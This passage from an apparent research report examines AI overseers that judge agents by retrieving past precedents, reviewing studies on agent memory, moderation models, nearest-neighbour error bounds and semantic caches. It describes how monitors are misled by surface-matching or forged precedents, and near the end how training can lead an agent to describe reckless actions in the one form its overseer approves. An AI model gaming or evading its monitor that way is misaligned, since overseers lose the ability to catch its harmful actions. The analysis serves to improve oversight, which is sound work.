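Two other studies tested agents doing tasks rather than overseers judging them. They are still useful because the agents retrieved and read similar past cases before acting, much as a judge model does before giving a verdict.

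In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that ran mostly on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent retrieves one to four similar past tasks and their stored outputs.

The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored outputs, a pattern the researchers call "experience-following". A good agent would show some of this, because similar tasks often need similar outputs. But two further tests with the driving agent suggest that it also copied mistakes. When the researchers kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's own stored paths with correct ones, it initially performed better. When they added errors to its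 starting memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

The researchers also compared four policies for what to store, measuring accuracy for the first and third agents and success rate for the driving agent.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every task | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
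| Tasks a language model approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the right answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing every task made the health records agent less accurate, even though its memory grew from 100 records to 2,411 and so contained much closer matches. The closer matches were often wrong, and the agent followed them. Its new mistakes then went into memory, where later tasks could retrieve them. With only checked records in memory, the agent was more than twice as accurate as with its original memory.

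The network agent is most like an overseer because it classifies its inputs. Storing every task hardly affected it, so copying may do less harm in some kinds of judgment than in others.

The agents did not always follow a record, even when the stored task looked similar to the new one. Sometimes their output was quite different from the stored output. The agent may have been setting aside a poor match in these cases, as a judge should do with S. Deleting records that had led to poor results still usually helped. When the researchers used the right answers to decide which records to delete, accuracy rose from 38.89% to 42.65% on health records and from 63.33% to 67.67% on network attacks. So a bad record may do harm even when the agent doesn't copy it, perhaps because it takes the place of a better one.

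An overseer's designer could similarly track which precedents were retrieved when a human overturned a verdict, and remove the worst. This needs reliable feedback. When a language model judged which records had been useful, deleting the others lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%.

### Mistakes that come back as rules

Deleting a bad record may not be enough if the agent has already learned from it. Many agents also store general rules or summaries that they write from their past tasks. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (October 2026) describe a process they call "error reproduction". A faulty rule leads the agent to act badly, the agent stores a record of what it did, and it later writes a new rule based on that record. The new rule can contain the same mistake even if someone has deleted the old rule.

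One experiment tested whether storing rules was worthwhile by comparing agents that stored them with agents that wrote rules for a single task and then discarded them. Both kinds of agent kept records of their past tasks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Model | Tasks | Stored guidance | Discarded guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
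| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance gave better results every time. This doesn't prove that earlier mistakes were causing new ones, because a stored rule can also do harm when applied to a task it doesn't suit. Tracing where the rules came from gives more direct evidence. In most of six settings, a rule was more likely to be associated with failure if it came from records the agent had made while using another rule associated with failure. The largest gap was 55 percentage points. But this evidence is only suggestive, because hard tasks could have caused both rules' failures.

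A smaller experiment tested the immediate effect on an agent of reading a bad rule. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of rules, one correct and one incorrect, and Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 app-based tasks. It succeeded on 23% of them with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect rules. It therefore completed about one fewer task with incorrect rules than with none. It may have ignored most of the incorrect rules, but it succeeded on so few tasks without rules that its success rate had little room to fall.

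This is a reason for overseers to be cautious about storing the judge model's own explanations. Reasons can make precedents easier to find and compare, but a wrong reason can mislead the judge in many later cases. AgentAuditor lowers this risk by starting from correct verdicts, although a correct verdict can still come with a bad reason. Checking the reasons before storing them may help. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new rule before an agent could store it, and success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%.

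### The same precedents, two different judges

Content moderation is one way to test models doing an overseer's work. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) compared two models, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. For each post, an embedding search found the five nearest precedents, and both models received the same five with the decisions on record. The search therefore could not be the reason if precedents helped one model and not the other.

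In the first set of tests, the models had to identify which rule a post broke, if any. They always received the full list of rules, whether or not they also received precedents. Two tests used Reddit comments, half of which broke a rule of the community where they appeared. The third used sentences labelled under Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. An answer counted as right only if the model picked the exact rule or correctly answered that the post broke none.

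| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, six large communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Reddit, all communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook policies | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents raised Jev's accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points. They made little difference to Laya on Reddit, and with them it scored very low on the Facebook policies, where it tended to flag nearly everything. With rules alone, Laya flagged every violation of the Facebook policies but named the right policy for only about a tenth of them.

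### Better judgment or just more flags

In the second set of tests, the models gave the probability that a post was offensive, and the researchers counted any post rated above 0.5 as flagged. Precedents can change such results by helping a model tell offensive posts from harmless ones, or by pushing all its probabilities up or down.

Suppose a model scores two offensive posts 0.6 and 0.3 and two harmless posts 0.4 and 0.1, and flags any post above 0.5. It flags only the first offensive post. If precedents add 0.25 to every score, it flags both offensive posts and one harmless post. It is no better at telling offensive posts from harmless ones, and the designer could have got the same result by lowering the threshold to 0.25. If precedents instead raise only the second offensive post, from 0.3 to 0.55, the model does get better at telling them apart, because it flags both offensive posts and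 neither harmless one.

AUROC, the ranking measure that Zhang and Ashley used for legal factors, separates the two effects. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. In the example, the model starts at 0.75 because it scores the offensive post above the harmless one in three of the four possible pairs. Adding 0.25 to every post's score leaves the AUROC at 0.75, while raising only the second offensive post's score brings it to 1.

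The table gives the results for about 14,000 tweets from the OLID collection and about 14,000 social media posts from the HateXplain collection. Each cell gives the figure without precedents, then with them.

| Collection | Model | AUROC | Share of posts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | Jev | .789 → .816 | 47.3% → 40.4% | 69.7% → 74.0% |
| OLID | Laya | .800 → .702 | 34.3% → 74.3% | 74.5% → 52.9% |
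| HateXplain | Jev | .749 → .755 | 81.1% → 67.0% | 56.3% → 63.3% |
| HateXplain | Laya | .604 → .515 | 60.8% → 97.4% | 56.1% → 43.3% |

Laya was slightly better than Jev at ranking the tweets until it received precedents. It then flagged more than twice as many tweets as before, and the share of offensive tweets it caught rose from 63.4% to 91.3%. But its ranking got worse, so lowering the threshold instead would have been a better way to catch more. Laya may have been reacting to offensive words in the precedents as if they were in the new post, though the researchers did not test this.

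With precedents, Laya's F1 score on HateXplain rose from 57.3% to 59.3%, but its ranking of the posts became almost as poor as guessing. The higher F1 score doesn't show that the precedents helped, because about 42% of the posts are offensive and a program that flagged every post would also score about 59%.

Precedents can also improve a model's ranking of cases while lowering its accuracy. On 3,689 posts from the social network Bluesky, precedents raised the AUROC of both models, from .902 to .940 for Jev and from .658 to .723 for Laya. But Laya's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 50.5%, because it again flagged far too many posts. The designer could raise the threshold for flagging and keep the better ranking.

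Precedents did not always help Jev either. They lowered its accuracy from 74.4% to 73.5% when the researchers asked it to label the same tweets "offensive" or "not offensive" instead of giving a probability.

### Whether Jev rejected bad precedents

Jev clearly made better use of its precedents than Laya did. It may have discarded the misleading ones, or it may have followed all five and done better because most were right. Mazzoni and Failla did not include deliberately misleading precedents. One way to tell which happened would be to look separately at the posts whose nearest precedents had the wrong decision. If Jev can set bad precedents aside, it should do about as well on those posts as it does with no precedents.

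Luo and colleagues' test of AgentAuditor provides more relevant evidence. When one of the three precedents was forged, most of the benefit of using precedents was lost. However, the forged case came with misleading reasoning, so it was probably more persuasive than an honest record such as S. A judge model that reads S carefully can see how it differs from the new case, but may still misjudge whether the difference matters, as language models often did with legal distinctions.

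### Rules and confidence as safeguards

Mazzoni and Failla's results offer little support for the idea that written rules help a judge model resist a bad precedent. In some of their tests, the models could choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that one of the retrieved precedents had broken. Adding the text of those rules lowered Jev's accuracy from 72.5% to 71.1% in the six large Reddit communities, and changed it by only a tenth of a point in the other two tests. Jev's answers seem to have depended mostly on the precedents.

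Limiting the choices in this way also prevents the judge model from recovering from a poor search. In the test on all Reddit communities, the precedents for violations of rules about titles included the right rule only 14.8% of the time. Jev's overall accuracy still looked good, at 58.3%, because it correctly cleared 90.0% of the harmless comments. But it named the right rule for only 26.5% of the violations, compared with 43.9% when it had the precedents and the full list of rules. A judge model can reject its precedents only if the designer allows answers beyond the ones they contain.

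Another safeguard is to send doubtful cases to a person. Jev and Laya give a confidence score with each answer. On the Bluesky posts, Jev's confidence was at least 0.8 for 71.9% of its decisions with precedents. Of those, 94.3% were right, compared with 86.7% of all its decisions, so people could review the rest and catch a good share of the mistakes. This would not work for Laya, which was right 63.4% of the time when it was confident and 66.0% overall.

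Even Jev's confidence might not help with a precedent like S. A past case that looks almost identical to the new one could make a judge model more confident in the wrong verdict, and that verdict would then not get human review. Mazzoni and Failla did not measure how confidence changes when the nearest precedent is misleading.

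## When does a similar case deserve the same verdict?

Precedents like S do much damage only if an overseer encounters them often. If nearly every case that looks like an old one also shares its structure, even a crude search and an uncritical judge model will give mostly right verdicts. How often surface and structural similarity occur together depends on the cases, so an overseer that is reliable in one job may not be in another.

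### Two conditions

Leake and Wilson (1999) turned the two assumptions behind case-based reasoning into conditions a designer can measure. Problem-solution regularity means that similar problems have similar solutions, and problem-distribution regularity means that new problems resemble those in the case library. Neither is guaranteed, and both can stop holding when the system's users, tasks or surroundings change.

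*Case-Base Maintenance* (Wilson, 2001) gives formulas for both, using two kinds of distance. The system's distance is whatever the search uses, such as 1 minus cosine similarity. The real distance is how far a past case's solution is from the right solution to the new problem, and someone outside the system has to judge it.

Problem-distribution regularity is the share of new problems that have a past case within a chosen system distance. Problem-solution regularity is the average chance that a case the search ranks closest is also among the best by the real distance. Suppose an overseer gets 100 new cases. A close precedent exists for 95 of them, but the closest precedent has the right verdict for only 60. Problem-distribution regularity is 0.95 and problem-solution regularity is 0.60, so the library covers these cases well but the search often picks a precedent with the wrong verdict. This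 happens with the deleted folder, where S is close but its verdict is wrong.

Problem-distribution regularity is easy to monitor because the search already produces the scores. It is much harder to monitor problem-solution regularity, which requires knowing the right answers. Wilson describes a partial remedy in which a program solves a problem and then searches the library again for the case with the most similar solution. If the second search finds a different case, the first probably missed a better one.

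However, the method fails when a solution is a single number. If a program gets the price of a bunch of carrots wrong, a light bulb that happens to cost the right amount is not a better case to compare the carrots with. Verdicts have the same problem, because thousands of unrelated precedents can share the label "unacceptable".

### What nearest-neighbour theory guarantees

In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a well-known result about copying the verdict of the single closest case. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014) state it exactly in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*. Let η(x) be the probability that "unacceptable" is the right verdict on a case with description x. η(x) can be strictly between 0 and 1 because the description may omit something important or reviewers may disagree.

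The best possible rule always picks the likelier verdict, so it is wrong with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is smaller. Its average error rate is written R\*. As the library grows without limit, the expected error rate of copying the closest case approaches the average of 2η(1 − η), which is never more than 2R\*(1 − R\*). With a large enough library, copying therefore makes at most about twice as many mistakes as the best possible rule.

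In an infinitely large library, the closest precedent has practically the same description as the new case, so "unacceptable" has the same probability η for both. Copying its verdict fails when one is "unacceptable" and the other isn't, which happens with probability η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η. If η is 0.9, the best rule is wrong 10% of the time and copying is wrong 18% of the time. A vote among the closest precedents does better, and its error rate falls to R\*, the best rule's error rate, if the number of voting precedents keeps growing but becomes an ever smaller share of the library.

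Cover and Hart assumed that stored and new cases are independent random draws from the same source. They also assumed that η doesn't jump, so two cases with nearly identical descriptions have nearly the same chance of deserving "unacceptable". (A jump is allowed at a description that keeps recurring exactly.) Mathematicians later showed that voting doesn't need this second assumption when cases are points in ordinary geometric space, as embeddings are.

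The assumption of an unlimited library is a bigger concern in practice. *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* shows that a finite library adds a further term to the bound on the error rate. S is consistent with Cover and Hart's theorem because an unlimited library would also contain a precedent closer than S to the case being judged. In that precedent, an agent would have deleted a very similar folder without checking, but a real library may not contain such a case.

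The theorem also compares copying verdicts only with the best rule that uses the same descriptions. If the logs leave out whether an agent checked for a copy, R\* will be high, and adding precedents won't lower it.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta show that mistakes cluster near the boundary between the two verdicts. When the k closest of n precedents vote, they come from a region that contains roughly k/n of all cases, and the vote is likely to go wrong only if much of that region belongs to the other verdict. CaseLaw, the Xiaohongshu moderator, uses the 16 nearest precedents. That region contains about 1.6% of all cases when the library has 1,000 precedents, and about 0.04% when it has 40,000, which fits CaseLaw's better scores with the larger library. But S and the new case are close together on opposite sides of the boundary, so mistakes like this one are among the last that a bigger library will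 fix.

### Details that don't matter

A bigger library also helps less when case descriptions include many irrelevant details. Langley and Iba (1993), in *Average-Case Analysis of a Nearest Neighbor Algorithm*, studied an idealized setting where each case is a list of yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely, and there are no recording errors. The right answer depends on whether a few relevant features are all present. In this setting, the number of stored cases needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant features. Roughly, each extra feature doubles the number of possible cases, so the library has to double to keep the same chance of containing an exact match.

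To see the effect on a small scale in the deleted-folder example, suppose the designer describes each case by ten features. Eight are surface features, such as the task, the folder and the command. The two structural features are whether the agent looked for another copy and whether it had grounds to think the data was recoverable. For simplicity, suppose S shares all eight surface features with the new case but neither structural one, while R shares both structural features but no surface ones.

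Past case S shares eight surface features with the new case, and past case R shares two structural features. If every feature counts equally, S scores 8 and R scores 2, so S is the closer match. If each structural feature counts w times as much as a surface feature, R scores 2w and is the closer match only when w is more than 4. If longer logs add eight more surface details that match S, w has to be more than 8.

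Most sound precedents would share some surface features by chance. Suppose each of the eight surface features has an even chance of matching. With equal weights, a sound precedent that matches on four of them and both structural features scores 6. A precedent with neither structural feature must match on at least seven surface features to beat it, which has a 9/256 chance, or about 3.5%. But if the library contains 100 such precedents and one sound one, the chance that at least one of them beats it is about 97%. A single sound precedent for a rare kind of mistake may therefore help little in a library full of ordinary cases.

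### A simple model of accuracy

The following model is an invention for illustration, and so are its numbers. Let *q* be the share of new cases whose nearest precedent also shares their structure. Assume the overseer always gets these right. Let *a* be the chance that it gets the verdict right anyway when the nearest precedent does not share the structure. Then:

accuracy = *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*

| | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.8 |
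|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| *q* = 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| *q* = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

With *a* at 0.3, accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.65 as *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The error rate is (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*), so a designer can reduce it with a better search, which raises *q*, or with a judge model that is better at setting aside bad precedents, which raises *a*. The choice of judge model makes a very large difference to overall accuracy when *q* is 0.5, but little difference when *q* is 0.9.

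The value of *a* also depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose 90% of cases are acceptable, and an overseer that copies its nearest precedent gets a random one whenever the structure doesn't match. The copied verdict will then be right 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so *a* looks high. But when the new case is unacceptable, the copied verdict will be right only 10% of the time. Overall accuracy can therefore look good while the overseer misses most of the unacceptable cases it is meant to catch. If the precedents mislead systematically, as S does, *a* would be close to 0 for a copying overseer.

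### Routine cases and new domains

Routine work, such as repeated spam or standard refund requests, should have a high *q*. Some evidence on ordinary questions comes from semantic caches, which reuse a language model's old answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, tested such caches on about 210,000 requests from two benchmarks. With a loose similarity threshold of 0.80, the reused answer was right about 89% of the time for chatbot questions and 60% for short search queries.

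These rates are a rough guide to how much *q* can vary between two everyday uses of the same method. They may be too low, because a human check found that the benchmarks' labels were unreliable for very similar questions and overstated error rates. But the chatbot benchmark has up to 23 versions of the same question, so good matches are probably easier to find there than in real traffic.

In a new domain, *q* is likely to fall. If an overseer built for office software starts monitoring agents in a hospital, its library may have few precedents that are close in any sense. Whether distant precedents still help seems to depend on the judge model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, gave language models worked examples from one set of reasoning problems before testing them on another. On logic puzzles, examples picked by embedding search from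 a set of deductive proofs raised Gemma3-27B's accuracy from 77.7% to 90.0%. On the same puzzles, examples picked by word-matching search from a different set lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma3-4B from about 56% to 36.7%.

Liu and colleagues think surface differences distract the smaller models, while larger ones can pick up the shared reasoning. The search method also mattered, since embedding search gave Gemma3-4B a small gain while word matching hurt it badly. These examples demonstrated a way of reasoning, so a judge model may learn from a precedent in a distant domain to look for missing checks without learning which checks a hospital requires.

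A library can adapt to a new domain if reliable feedback is available. Xiong and colleagues sorted the tasks of their health records and driving agents into three groups by similarity, then gave each agent one group at a time. Agents that stored only outputs checked against the right answer generally did nearly as well as when the tasks were mixed. But all three groups came from the same collection, so this was a milder change than a move from offices to hospitals.

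### When the policy changes

After a policy change, the verdicts on old cases can be out of date even though new cases still resemble them. Wilson gives the example of a route planner whose stored routes stop working because roads have closed. New route requests are still similar to old ones, so problem-distribution regularity stays high, and a designer who monitored only similarity scores would miss the problem.

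The model's assumption that shared structure guarantees the right verdict also fails when policy changes. Suppose an overseer is right 93% of the time, and a new policy reverses the right verdict on a fifth of cases. If the library keeps its old labels, and the overseer was equally accurate on the affected cases, its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.07, or about 0.76. CaseLaw avoided such a drop in its policy-change test because its team had already relabelled the library.

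Wilson instead suggests leaving old cases alone and adding a rule that corrects their solutions after retrieval. Wilson tested this on a program that estimated college tuition from data on 1,302 colleges, with simulated price rises each year. When the program's errors built up, it estimated the trend and adjusted the prices it retrieved to match. In a representative run with 2% inflation over 15 years, the average error on randomly chosen colleges was 18% with no learning, 17% when the program only stored new cases, and 14% when it corrected for the trend. When the queries were about a group of similar colleges, storing new cases did slightly better than correcting for the trend (13% against 14%), and doing both was best (12%).

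An overseer could similarly have a rule to re-examine every approval of a certain kind made before a certain date. This is harder than correcting for inflation, which raises all prices by roughly the same proportion. A new policy reverses some verdicts and leaves others alone, so someone has to write a rule that distinguishes them.

### When a system learns from the overseer

Developers often use an overseer's verdicts as rewards in training, which could make surface matches much more common. Cover and Hart's theorem requires the cases to be independent of the library, but they no longer would be, because the system's behavior would depend on what the overseer had approved.

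Suppose an agent can describe a reckless action in ten ways, all equally common at first. The overseer catches nine of them but approves the tenth because that description resembles approved precedents, so it initially catches 90% of reckless actions. Training penalizes the nine descriptions and rewards the tenth. The agent may then learn to use the tenth nearly every time, in which case the overseer will miss nearly every reckless action, even though neither its library nor its judge model has changed.

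The agent only has to learn what approved cases look like for this to happen, and does not need to plan any deception. An accuracy figure from before training could therefore be badly out of date afterwards. Similarity scores might even rise, because the new cases would look more like the precedents in the library.

### What a similarity threshold misses

A common safeguard is to send a case to a person when no precedent is close enough. This should work well for unfamiliar cases, such as the first ones from a hospital. It doesn't work for surface matches, because they get high similarity scores. In the word-count version of the deleted folder example, S scores higher than R, so any single threshold that accepts R also accepts S. Separate thresholds for each precedent, like CaseLaw's, could accept R and exclude S.

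Semantic caches have the same difficulty. Xin and Abouelseoud give the example of asking how to pause a subscription and asking how to cancel one, which are very similar questions that need different answers. The table uses their results to show the effect of raising the threshold. The last column is their error rate, which is a share of all requests, divided by the share of requests that got a reused answer.

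| Questions | Threshold | Requests given a reused answer | Reused answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot questions | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% |
| Chatbot questions | 0.97 | 72.8% | 7.1% |
| Chatbot questions | 0.99 | 36.1% | 7.4% |
| Search queries | 0.80 | 85.6% | 40.1% |
| Search queries | 0.97 | 28.1% | 16.6% |
| Search queries | 0.99 | 10.9% | 12.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.97 clearly helped. For chatbot questions, raising it further to 0.99 halved the number of reused answers without making them more reliable. The unreliable labels may explain some of the remaining errors, since they were a problem mainly at high similarity. But the pattern agrees with earlier work on a cache called vCache. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports that in that work, the scores of right and wrong matches overlapped heavily and the best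 threshold varied widely between stored entries.

Xin and Abouelseoud also tried having a second, small model check borderline matches. A perfect checker would have let the cache reuse answers for an extra 20 to 28 percent of requests at the same error rate. An off-the-shelf checker gained at most about three percentage points on chatbot questions, and on search queries it usually did worse than a plain threshold. After training on labelled borderline matches from the same source, the checker beat the threshold in all 18 tests on three datasets, with best gains of 0.9 to 6.9 points. It tolerated wrong labels on up to about 30 percent of its training examples.

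For an overseer, this suggests that a general sense of relevance is not enough, and that a checker needs to be trained on examples of the distinctions that matter in its own work. Such training can also go out of date. On several years of real customer-support messages, training made the checker worse because the share of correct matches changed over time.

Another safeguard is to refer a case to a person when its nearest precedents have different verdicts. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta mention this as a way to choose which cases people should label, along with choosing the cases farthest from any labelled one. It would catch the deleted folder case if the library also had a nearby precedent in which an agent deleted a cache without checking. If all the nearest precedents resemble S, they will have the same verdict and nobody will review the new case.

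To find such mistakes, people have to check a random sample of the cases where the precedents are close and unanimous. If 5% of those verdicts are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about ten mistakes. That is usually enough to reveal a problem, and perhaps to show which details the search doesn't account for.
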